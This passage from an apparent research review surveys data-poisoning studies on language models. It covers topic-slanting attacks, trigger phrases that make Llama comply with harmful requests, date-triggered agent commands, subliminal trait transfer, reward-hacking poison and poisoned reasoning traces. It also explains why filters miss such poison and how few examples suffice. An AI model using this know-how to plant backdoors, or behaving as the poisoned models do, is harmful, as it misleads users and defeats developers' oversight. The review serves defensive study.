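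Planting this behaviour took more poisoned data than planting a slant. It first appeared at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 260 examples, and levelled off at 2%. The poisoned model also inserted the line far less often than the teacher, which did so 95.7% of the time when told to. Yan and colleagues suggest that there was no stable pattern to learn, because the line has nothing to do with the task and can go almost anywhere. Another possible reason is that the test differed from the training data. HumanEval asks for the completion of a partly written function, while the training prompts asked for new code. The 13-billion-parameter model inserted the line less often than the smaller one, perhaps because larger models are better at ignoring noise in their training data.

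### Why competent answers are hard to filter

Deleting the instruction leaves a mismatch between the question and the answer, which Yan and colleagues tried to use to filter out poisoned examples. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every demonstration from 0 to 5, discarded those below a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. This removed most of the poison in most settings, but also about 82% of the whole dataset. The paper gives the size and poisoning rate of each filtered set, so readers can calculate how many of the 520 poisoned examples remained.

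| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples left | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 0.03% |
| Print statement in code | 6 | 0.07% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 14 | 0.15% |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 106 | 1.14% |

Discarding 82% of the examples at random would have left about 90 poisoned ones. The filter was therefore excellent on the first four behaviours, barely better than chance on positive answers about abortion, and slightly worse than chance on positive answers about Biden, where the poisoning rate went up. In the first four cases, the planted behaviour fell to roughly the level that the typed instruction produced in a clean model. In the other three, the filter weakened the behaviour, but less effectively.

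Losing four-fifths of the data may be acceptable when a machine wrote it at almost no cost. It would be very expensive for a developer that pays experts for two hours of work on each answer, though expert answers might score higher and so be discarded less often.

The filter missed poisoned answers that were slanted but otherwise good. A stray print statement is plainly out of place in a program, and a relentlessly hostile account of a company looks inaccurate, but praise for Biden looked much like what the clean model already wrote. GPT-4's ratings are consistent with this. The negative slants on Biden and OpenAI lowered the quality of the poisoned models' answers on those topics by 2.0 and 2.6 points, while the positive slants on Biden and abortion lowered it by only 0.7. Poison that gets past the filter because it resembles ordinary output will often have little effect, as with the positive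 slant on Biden, but the positive slant on abortion, which had doubled the share of positive answers, also got past it.

In one of the paper's examples, the negatively slanted model was asked about Biden's position on gun violence. It correctly listed several of his proposals, then added that many critics thought they didn't go far enough. GPT-4 rated this answer 7 out of 10. Nothing in it is false, and an honest contributor could have written it. A reviewer would see the slant only by reading many answers on the topic together and noticing that they all end that way. Data vendors who check demonstrations one at a time would struggle to catch it. When Yan and colleagues read the outputs themselves, they also found the bias hard to identify without looking things up elsewhere.

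Their other defence left the model unchanged and added to every prompt a request for accurate, unbiased answers. This had almost no effect on the slants and only some effect on the inserted code. The request worked better when they poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where it cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

### Later models and stronger teachers

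Researchers have since tried machine-written poison on much better models than Llama and Alpaca, which date from early 2023. For *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had Anthropic's Claude 3 write questions about Biden and answer them like a Fox News personality. They mixed 25 to 100 of these answers into sets of 5,000 examples. After five epochs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the poisoned GPT-4o mini but not the poisoned GPT-4 or GPT-4o. In tests on 24 open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models generally learned the bias more strongly, but in Google's Gemma 2 series, larger models learned it less strongly.

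This was an easy test for the attacker. The clean examples were book passages, cut in two so that the model learned to continue them. They included no ordinary answers to questions, so there was little in the data to counteract the slanted answers. A real instruction-tuning set would contain thousands of even-handed answers.

Over-refusal has also become more selective. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* used GPT-4o to write refusals to harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or supporters of the Democratic Party. The researchers also added the same questions about other groups, with helpful answers, to teach the model to refuse because of the group. When 2% of the training data was poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of questions about the chosen group. Models in the main tests refused only about 2% of questions on other subjects. But the researchers trained for 100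 epochs, compared with three for Alpaca, so the model saw every refusal 100 times. A contributor would also have to supply the helpful answers about other groups, which take up space in the dataset.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the virtual prompt experiment on Llama 2 with GPT-4 as the teacher. They assumed that the attacker was the model's own developer, so their lowest poisoning rate was 5%, far above what one contributor could manage in a large set. Another model rated the answers' negativity from 0 to 1. The unpoisoned model's answers scored 0.13 on every topic. At the 5% rate, virtual prompts raised this to 0.45 for Biden, 0.51 for OpenAI and 0.25 for abortion. Positive slants lowered it to 0.10 at best. This is weak evidence that positive slants are hard to plant, because a negativity score that starts at 0.13 has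 little room to fall.

In a comparison run, Llama 2 wrote its own poisoned answers, and at the same 5% rate the score for Biden stayed at 0.13. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's better writing. That may be right, but the two attacks also used different training settings. Shu and colleagues had found that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was about as good a teacher as GPT-3.5 Turbo, although placing a brand name is easier than arguing subtly against someone. If the teacher's quality does matter, attackers are better off now than in 2023, because today's chatbots write far better than text-davinci-003 did.

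Two studies from 2026 removed the visible slant. In *Phantom Transfer*, the teacher model had a hidden instruction to feel warmly about a target such as Ronald Reagan, and the researchers discarded every answer in which they could detect the target. The remaining answers were short and looked ordinary. The researchers trained models on 20,000 of them and asked the models to name their favourites. Llama 3.1 named Reagan 74% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3 96%, compared with 0% after clean training. Google's Gemma 4 named him only 6% of the time. A language model given the details of the attack identified less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Having another model rewrite every answer helped a little more, reducing how often GPT-4.1 named Reagan from 80% to 60%.

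Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, gave teacher models hidden instructions that stated social stereotypes as facts, then had them write stories and code that never mentioned the stereotyped groups. On a standard test of stereotyping, Llama 3.1's bias score rose by an average of 25.2 points after training on the stories and 15.8 after training on the code. These figures probably overstate the effect of the hidden instructions, because they are peaks across several epochs and the main comparison is with the original model, not with one trained on stories by an unbiased teacher. The score also rises when a model gets worse at recognising that a question has no answer, which fine-tuning on fiction could cause by itself.

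Every training example behind these figures came from a biased teacher. *Phantom Transfer* also tested mixtures, such as 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones, but that is still a far larger share than 50 among thousands. The two studies suggest that open-ended tasks pass on a bias best. In *Phantom Transfer*, a model trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts named the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts. A teacher has more freedom in an essay or a recommendation than in a unit conversion, and developers buy many essays and recommendations from experts.

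Researchers still use this basic method. *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, makes some of its test data by having a model answer harmless requests under a system prompt that gives it a negative persona.

### When contributors draft with chatbots

A contributor who asks a chatbot for a draft and pastes in the result has already carried out most of the attacker's procedure. The only missing step is adding the hidden instruction. A dishonest contributor could type it, or it could be in a prompt template that contributors share or in the system prompt of a writing tool, where its users would never see it.

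Whoever writes the instruction can choose either design. An instruction that applies to everything works like AutoPoison and affects whatever prompts the contributors receive. One that applies only to a certain topic works like a virtual prompt, but it produces no poisoned examples until somebody is assigned that topic. Contributors who also write the prompts can introduce the topic themselves.

Using a teacher also saves the contributor work. A chatbot can draft fifty answers in minutes, and the contributor only has to check that they will pass review. The experiments don't show how well this would work for long expert answers, because Yan and colleagues asked for answers of under 100 words on general topics, and nobody with specialist knowledge reviewed them.

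A vendor that could reliably recognise machine-written text would catch these poisoned answers along with other machine-written ones. Poor work is sometimes recognisable. A founding engineer at Dexterity, which makes warehouse robots, complained to The Information that image labels bought from Scale AI seemed almost AI-generated. Fluent prose from a good chatbot is harder to detect, especially after a contributor has edited it. And if many honest contributors also draft with chatbots, evidence that a machine wrote an answer is only weak evidence that someone slanted it.

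## How many poisoned examples are needed, and what clean data does to the number

The 520 poisoned examples that slanted answers about Joe Biden made up 1% of Alpaca. That experiment and most of the others described so far can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data mattered, because the researchers varied the amount of poison but not the amount of clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

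### A fixed number of poisoned examples in a growing dataset

Llama 3.1 8B normally refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues trained it to comply whenever a nonsense phrase of three Latin-looking words followed the request. Their training sets contained three kinds of example:

- harmless instructions with ordinary answers
- harmful requests followed by the phrase, with answers that complied (the poison)
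- harmful requests without the phrase, with refusals

The number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, and harmless instructions made up the rest. The researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trained on each set once in batches of 32, and repeated every setting five times.

The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. One model, examined in detail, had trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase and with none that lacked it. It refused 93% of harmful requests followed by a similar but incorrect phrase.

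The researchers also had software search for a simple formula that fitted their results. For Llama it found

$$\text{ASR}(k, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $k$ is the poison count and $n$ is the size of the training set. As $k$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, and the size of the set stops mattering. The table applies the formula to a few cases.

| Poisoned examples | Training set | Poisoning rate | Predicted success |
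|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 20% | 86% |
| 200 | 100,000 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 61% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% | 49% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

With 200 poisoned examples, the attack's predicted success rate is the same in a set of 1,000 examples as in a set of 100,000, although the poisoning rate is 100 times higher in the smaller set. Two poisoned examples among 1,000 have almost no effect, even though the poisoning rate is the same as for 200 among 100,000. To succeed 80% of the time, an attacker would need about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller set and 34 in the larger one.

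The formula only summarizes the data. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, and this one can't exceed 86%, although the model described above reached 96%.

Every poisoned example had a matching refusal, so an attack with 200 poisoned examples involved 400 relevant ones, half of them refusals. The data that grew a hundredfold was mostly harmless instructions, which neither support nor contradict the planted rule. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute this kind of poison, but not what happens when a developer adds far more refusals or has none. An attacker might not have to write the refusals, since many developers include their own in safety training.

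Another of their tests partly fills this gap. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when the phrase followed a question. Every clean example was a question in English with an English answer, so all the clean data showed the model what to do without the trigger. In sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Even a hundredfold increase in directly contrasting data hardly protected the model. (The fitted formula for this test puts the 80% point at 32 to 37 examples, well below the measured range, perhaps because the paper rounds one of its constants to a single digit.)

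GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues can't say why, because OpenAI doesn't publish details of its fine-tuning method.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the German test with 1,000 examples, reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The developer chooses this setting, and a contributor would have no way of knowing it.

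The order of the data also affected attacks on Llama, which worked best when the poison was spread evenly through training. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the harmless data that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant, but it had little effect if the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it often does in practice. Developers normally shuffle their data, which spreads the poison evenly and so unintentionally gives the attacker the most favourable order.

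Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in pretraining. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents made models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters output gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were too few for any of these models. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

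### Behaviours that take more examples

The model could already comply with requests and answer in German, so the poison only had to teach it when to do so. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific behavior. They trained an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, to add one particular unrequested command whenever the system date fell in a chosen year. The poisoned and clean examples were the same conversations, apart from the date and the extra command.

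The experiment covered 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the model added the command in at least 90% of triggered tests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even though 750 is almost half of the training data when there are only 795 clean examples. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoning rate changed, which supports Souly and colleagues' conclusion that the count matters, although the count needed here was more than ten times theirs.

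Near this threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. Four runs with identical data and settings had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%, but they ended with almost the same training loss, so a developer watching the loss could not have told them apart.

The developer's clean data did help hide the backdoor. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors appeared in no more than 2% of tests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 were that well hidden. A contributor's poisoned examples would rarely outnumber the clean ones, because a contributor would supply far less than half of the data.

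In pretraining, planting behaviour in agents also seems much harder than producing gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, but after fine-tuning, its 4-billion-parameter model showed the planted behaviour in only 22.5% of tests, even with 32 attempts at each. By comparison, the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to produce gibberish made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens.

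### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In a 2024 paper first titled *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues tested whether data poisoning would become less of a problem on its own as developers built bigger models. It became more of a problem in most of the model series they tested, with Gemma 2 the exception.

Larger models were also easier to poison in several newer studies. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 needed at least 23 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, while the 7-billion-parameter version needed 15 or fewer. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned reasoning traces, found that success rose with model size, and *Phantom Transfer* found the same with Gemma 3 models. Gemma 2's resistance in Bowen and colleagues' tests therefore doesn't seem to be a lasting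 feature of Google's models, although their study and *Phantom Transfer* planted different behaviours.

Wan and colleagues and Yan and colleagues each found that larger models were easier to poison with some behaviours and harder with others. One possible explanation is that larger models are better both at learning coherent patterns and at ignoring noise. Slanting every answer about one person is a coherent pattern, while a print statement at a random place in a program is closer to noise. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* offers a related explanation for Xu and colleagues' poisoned instructions, which is that larger models follow instructions better.

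The clearest evidence that a larger model can help a developer comes from poisoned pretraining data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes adding biased public discussions to pretraining data so that models would favour one of two entities. After ordinary instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. But these are all very small models, and a contributor's poison arrives during fine-tuning, so there may be no later clean stage to remove it.

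These comparisons mostly give every model the same data, whereas developers tend to train larger models on more. Souly and colleagues also gave larger models more data in their pretraining runs, and the number of poisoned examples needed stayed about the same. In principle, this could be because larger models learn poison more easily and the additional clean data offsets that. But when the researchers halved or doubled the clean data for their two smaller models, the number hardly changed. For this simple behaviour, neither model size nor the amount of clean data seems to matter much.

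Nobody has published a comparable series of tests on current frontier models. The existing evidence gives developers no reason to expect a larger model to need more poisoned examples.

### Clean data that makes the poison stronger

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean data barely weakened the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made the poison work. The title refers to homeopathy's false claim that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

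To make the poisoned examples, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to respond only in German, then asked it to continue number sequences for a user called Michael. A filter kept only plain lists of integers, so these examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model continued sequences without the instruction, for users with other names or none. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B and gave it everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story.

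After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added to the same 5,000, it answered in German 72% of the time when the user was called Michael, and never for anybody else.

Adding data also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues checked whether the extra steps were responsible. They trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture had taken, and it still gave no German answers. Another model, trained on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, answered in German at most 4% of the time. The models rarely or never answered in German because they had no evidence of how lists for other users differed.

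The researchers also fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that were poisoned. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, rose to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all were. In a second, independent set of runs, the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the peak came at 35%, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact numbers.

#### Bird names and reward hacking

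Teaching a model German through number lists depends on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated output. Clarke and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in data with no teacher model. They took bird names from a book published in 1838 and split them into obsolete and current names. Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name in the poisoned examples, while James or Alice asked and got a current name in the clean ones.

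When the user was Michael, Qwen3-8B trained on 600 poisoned examples alone answered general questions like a 19th-century person 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. Gemma 3 4B, trained on the same mixture, did so 77.3% of the time. These rates are probably too high, because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. A person checked 220 Gemma answers from a related set of runs that the scoring model had counted as 19th-century, and only 55.5% had a coherent 19th-century voice. The others contained scattered archaic or historical details, but these too appeared only for Michael.

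The third test used reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a scoring rule while ignoring its purpose. For example, one task was to write a definition that would be scored on its share of technical keywords, and the poisoned answer was little more than a list of keywords. The system prompt for the poisoned examples told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes use such prompts so that the model connects the bad behaviour with the instruction and doesn't show it elsewhere. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal system prompt.

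Every training set had 970 examples. After training on poison alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned under the grading prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 of the examples (20%) were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, it stayed at 4.5%. This effect is smaller than in the other tests, and choosing the best of five epochs for each run slightly inflated it. But here every run had the same number of training steps, and 194 poisoned examples led to more misaligned answers than 970 did.

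#### What the effect requires

When the researchers removed the trigger names from all the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

Clean data seems to work differently when the planted trait is meant to appear everywhere. The main attack in *Phantom Transfer* had no trigger, and the share of poison determined the result. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This is probably because clean answers contradict a trait meant for every prompt, whereas clean answers to Alice don't contradict a trait meant only for Michael.

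The effect also depends on the clean data resembling the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the German answers vanished. Replacing only half of them weakened the effect but did not end it. In the bird test, clean data with the modern names of the same birds produced the strongest contrast. Reward hacking depended less on a close match. Its rate was 6.7% with poison alone, 15.7% with the most closely matched clean data, 9.7% with Alpaca data, and 6.0% with school mathematics problems.

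The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B. At the end of training, the rate of German answers was 18% with 500 poisoned lists, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500. The minimum seems to depend on batch size, the number of examples the model processes at once. With 500 poisoned lists, batches of 128 or 256 sometimes produced German answers, but batches of 16, 32 and 64 never did. The attack began to work at roughly one poisoned list per batch. With so few poisoned lists, adding clean data eventually weakened the attack. The best runs reached 24% with 25,000 clean lists but only 2% with 200,000.

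This can't be a general rule about batches, because Souly and colleagues planted their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo with a batch size of one. The difference is probably in how strongly each example changes the weights. A German answer to an English question is very surprising training data, so even one changes them a lot. A list of numbers written by a model that is thinking in German changes them only slightly, and the surrounding clean batches might cancel that out.

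In all three tests, the researchers measured behaviour beyond what the poisoned examples contained. They found no such effect with a set of risky financial advice. There, 200 poisoned examples with a system prompt asking for malicious behaviour already made at least 44% of answers under that prompt misaligned. Clean data then removed the misalignment under other prompts, much as in Pallakonda and colleagues' tests. So poison that works well alone probably doesn't need dilution, although clean data can still help to hide it.

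### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of how dilution could strengthen poison. It treats the amount of the trait in training example $i$, written $y_i$, as the sum of a contribution from the task and a contribution from the trigger:

$$y_i = \beta_{\text{task}} u_i + \beta_{\text{trig}} v_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$u_i$ is the strength of the task feature, such as a request to continue a sequence of numbers, and $v_i$ is the strength of the trigger feature, the name Michael. The model learns the coefficients $\beta_{\text{task}}$ and $\beta_{\text{trig}}$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise.

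A poisoned example has both features, with $u_i = \varphi$ and $v_i = s$, and its average amount of the trait is $\theta$. A clean example has $u_i = \varphi\sqrt{q}$ and $v_i = 0$, and its average amount of the trait is zero. Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same kind of prompt.

The coefficients come from ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. With $e_i$ for the part of $y_i$ that the two contributions leave unexplained, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty, the quantity to minimise is

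$$\sum_i e_i^2 + \lambda\,\beta_{\text{task}}^2 + \lambda\,\beta_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The penalty represents the fact that fine-tuning tends to keep a model close to its original state. A strong feature can produce a given response with a small coefficient, so the penalty favours strong features. Clarke and colleagues assume that the whole format of the task is a much stronger feature than one name ($\varphi \gg s$).

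It is easier to work with the contributions themselves, $b_{\text{task}} = \varphi\beta_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}} = s\beta_{\text{trig}}$. Their penalties are $a = \lambda/\varphi^2$ and $c = \lambda/s^2$, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and leaving out the noise, setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$(a + q\,n_c)\, b_{\text{task}} = c\, b_{\text{trig}} = n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})$$

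The effect follows from the first equality, in which each contribution is inversely proportional to the number in front of it. Without clean data, that number is the small $a$ for the task and the large $c$ for the trigger, so the task contributes nearly all of the total. Each clean example of the same kind increases the penalty on the task's contribution, because the example contains the task but not the trait.

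A chat prompt from Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so only $b_{\text{trig}}$ affects the answer. Solving the equations gives the fraction of the trait that the model shows there:

$$L = \frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The table works this out for 5,000 poisoned examples, using the paper's illustrative constants $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$.

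| Clean examples | Similarity $q$ | Task's contribution | Trigger's contribution, $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,450 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

With no clean data, the fitted model accounts for the trait almost perfectly but ties it to the number task, so when Michael asks for a story, he gets an ordinary English one. With 1,450 clean examples, the number task and the name contribute equally, and with 100,000, nearly all the weight is on the name. Adding unrelated data doesn't shift any weight to the name. However much clean data the developer adds, $L$ can't exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is 0.77 here and would be 0.21 with 400 poisoned examples. In the model, this ceiling is why a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed.

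The researchers picked the constants to give curves of roughly the right shape, so these fractions are not predicted rates of German answers, and the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72% is no evidence for the model. Measurements inside the networks give the model some independent support. After training on poison alone, the network's internal state shifted slightly towards German on all prompts, and somewhat more for Michael. After training on the mixture, it shifted a lot for Michael and almost not at all for other names.

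Several results don't fit:

- The formula keeps $L$ near zero for any amount of poison without clean data. Gemma 3 4B nevertheless began answering Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and did so every time with 200,000.
- When the total is fixed and $q$ is 1, the formula puts the peak at 50% poison. The peak for German was at 30% to 35%, although the clean and poisoned lists had the same format. A lower $q$ would move the peak, but there is no independent measurement of $q$.
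- In a test with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave only 26%. With the constants above, $L$ would rise from 0.75 to 0.98.
- The model contains no batches and no optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. In the experiments, switching to a simpler optimiser abolished the German answers completely.

Clarke and colleagues present this explanation of why contrast helps as a hypothesis. It is plausible, but an attacker couldn't use it to work out how much poison to supply. Their experiments used small models, and most trained only a small set of additional weights. When they trained all of Gemma's weights, the model learned to answer Michael in German, but in 6 of 9 runs it later lost the habit.

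### Why one number can't describe the risk

The number of poisoned examples needed can vary by a factor of ten or more depending on the target behaviour alone. Suppose a contributor supplies 50 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, or 0.5% of the data. By Souly and colleagues' formula, Llama would then comply with harmful requests after a trigger phrase about 86% of the time. The same 50 examples would be borderline for making GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, and far fewer than the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for an extra command or the 500 number lists needed to have any effect on Qwen3-8B.

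The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how many passes the developer makes through the data. Wan and colleagues' mislabelled reviews worked far better after ten passes than after two. Clarke and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned lists seen ten times did almost as much as 50,000 seen once, when the clean data grew in proportion. Poison counts from experiments with ten passes may therefore be too low for a developer who makes only one. The learning rate, batch size and choice of model, none of which the supplier controls, add further uncertainty.

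A developer can't remove that uncertainty by testing a vendor's batch alone. If every example from one vendor shares a template or a turn of phrase, a model can learn that feature as the trigger by contrast with other vendors' work on the same tasks. A test model trained only on the suspect batch might then show nothing, as Qwen3-8B did with its 5,000 lists. Mixing the batch with comparable demonstrations from elsewhere, in several proportions, would be more informative, as long as the evaluation prompts include the shared feature. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining data, but haven't tested whether this works.

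## Experiments on reasoning demonstrations

Demonstrations for maths, science and code often include a reasoning trace, which the model learns to reproduce along with the final answer. The trace is usually much longer than the answer, so it supplies most of the tokens the model learns from. It is also the part reviewers are least likely to check, because checking the steps can mean redoing the problem, while comparing a final answer with a known result can take seconds.

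Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, note that reasoning traces are often 4,096 to 20,000 tokens long. Clean traces contain false starts and detours, so a planted passage can look like another detour. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to flag examples with logical inconsistencies. It flagged 43.9% of the examples in a clean dataset and 63.8% of those in one of their poisoned sets. A developer who discarded everything it flagged would lose nearly half of the clean data and still keep more than a third of that poisoned set.

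Insisting on flawless traces would also mean discarding some useful ones. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The full set gave better scores on two maths competitions, 50.0% against 43.3% and 53.3% against 33.3%, though its larger size may explain some of the gap. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that machine-written traces with wrong final answers could teach a model more than correct human-written ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), deleting or shuffling steps hurt the trained model far more than changing the content within them. A false statement in an otherwise orderly trace may therefore have little effect on benchmark scores.

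### Chemistry solutions that recommend a textbook

Most earlier attacks on reasoning data put a trigger in the question and a wrong answer after the flawed trace, so checking the answers could expose them. *Thought-Transfer*, published in January 2026, left every question and final answer unchanged and altered only the traces. It started from s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with reasoning traces that *s1* (2025) introduced. The researchers made the poison in three steps:

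1. They picked ten organic chemistry problems from the set. They call these carriers, because the traces of these problems will carry the planted material.
2. They wrote ten questions of the kind they wanted to influence, such as which textbooks best explain a certain type of synthesis. A reasoning model answered them under an instruction to recommend *The Organic Chemist* by John Doe, a book that doesn't exist.
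3. They combined each of the resulting traces with a carrier's trace, and put the combined trace between the carrier's original question and its original, correct answer.

The experiments used two ways of combining the traces. Concatenation puts one trace after the other, with a linking phrase to the effect that the user is also asking about something else. This makes the trace much longer and the change of subject abrupt. Merging uses a language model to rewrite the two traces as a single line of thought. One merged trace begins by recalling the relevant concepts from *The Organic Chemist*, then applies them to choose the right reactant.

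The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on the whole set for three epochs and asked it 100 new questions about the target subject. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the planted behaviour. All four attacks used ten organic chemistry carriers, 1% of the training set.

| Planted behaviour | Subject of test questions | Concatenated | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the fictional textbook | Organic chemistry | 78.7 | 79.0 |
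| Misstates a chemistry concept | Organic chemistry | 34.3 | 43.0 |
| Recommends a particular VPN service | Online privacy | – | 69.0 |
| Overstates how anonymous a VPN makes its user | Online privacy | – | 22.0 |

The model never recommended the textbook in answers on other subjects, and the rate was also 0% before training. In a test that varied the poisoning rate, success was 0% with clean reasoning data, so training on reasoning traces doesn't produce the behaviour by itself. With 2% poison, success rose to more than 80%.

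The chemistry concept was aromaticity, a kind of stability found in certain ring-shaped molecules. The poisoned traces taught the false rule that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic. The model then wrongly classified a well-known five-membered ring as not aromatic. In another example, it correctly classified an eight-membered ring as not aromatic but gave the false rule as part of its reason, so a successful attack didn't always produce a wrong conclusion. The researchers think false concepts were harder to plant because they compete with correct information from pretraining.

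The VPN results look the most surprising. (A VPN, or virtual private network, encrypts a user's internet traffic and routes it through another server.) The model recommended the service in 69% of its answers to privacy questions, although none of the training questions was about privacy. However, the attackers had put privacy reasoning in the traces for chemistry questions. In one concatenated example, the trace switches from reactants to a user's medical privacy. A merged one compares choosing reagents carefully with protecting research data. The model therefore had to apply privacy reasoning from its training data to real privacy questions, which is a smaller generalization than going from pure chemistry to VPNs. Still, a buyer who sorted the dataset by question would find nothing about privacy to inspect.

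The attack worked best on code. The researchers took 20,000 programming examples and poisoned 200, chosen at random from tasks other than web scraping, which was the target. The trained model then imported a common web-scraping library under a wrong name in 98% of tests. In one test it first recalled the correct name, then reasoned that the wrong one was the latest version. An attacker could publish a malicious package under that name. The researchers attribute the high success rate to the simple, predictable form of an import line and to the variety of the poisoned examples. They also used 20 times as many poisoned examples as in the chemistry tests, but the poisoning rate was 1% in both, so the comparison can't show whether ten would have been enough among 20,000.

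Two automatic filters did poorly on the chemistry carriers. A perplexity threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones. The second filter used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each trace for irrelevant tangents and breaks in logic. At a threshold that discarded 14% of the clean traces, it caught 41% of the concatenated poisoned traces but only 18% of the merged ones. Merged traces were hardest to catch when the planted material was also about chemistry.

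### Whether the poison improves benchmark scores

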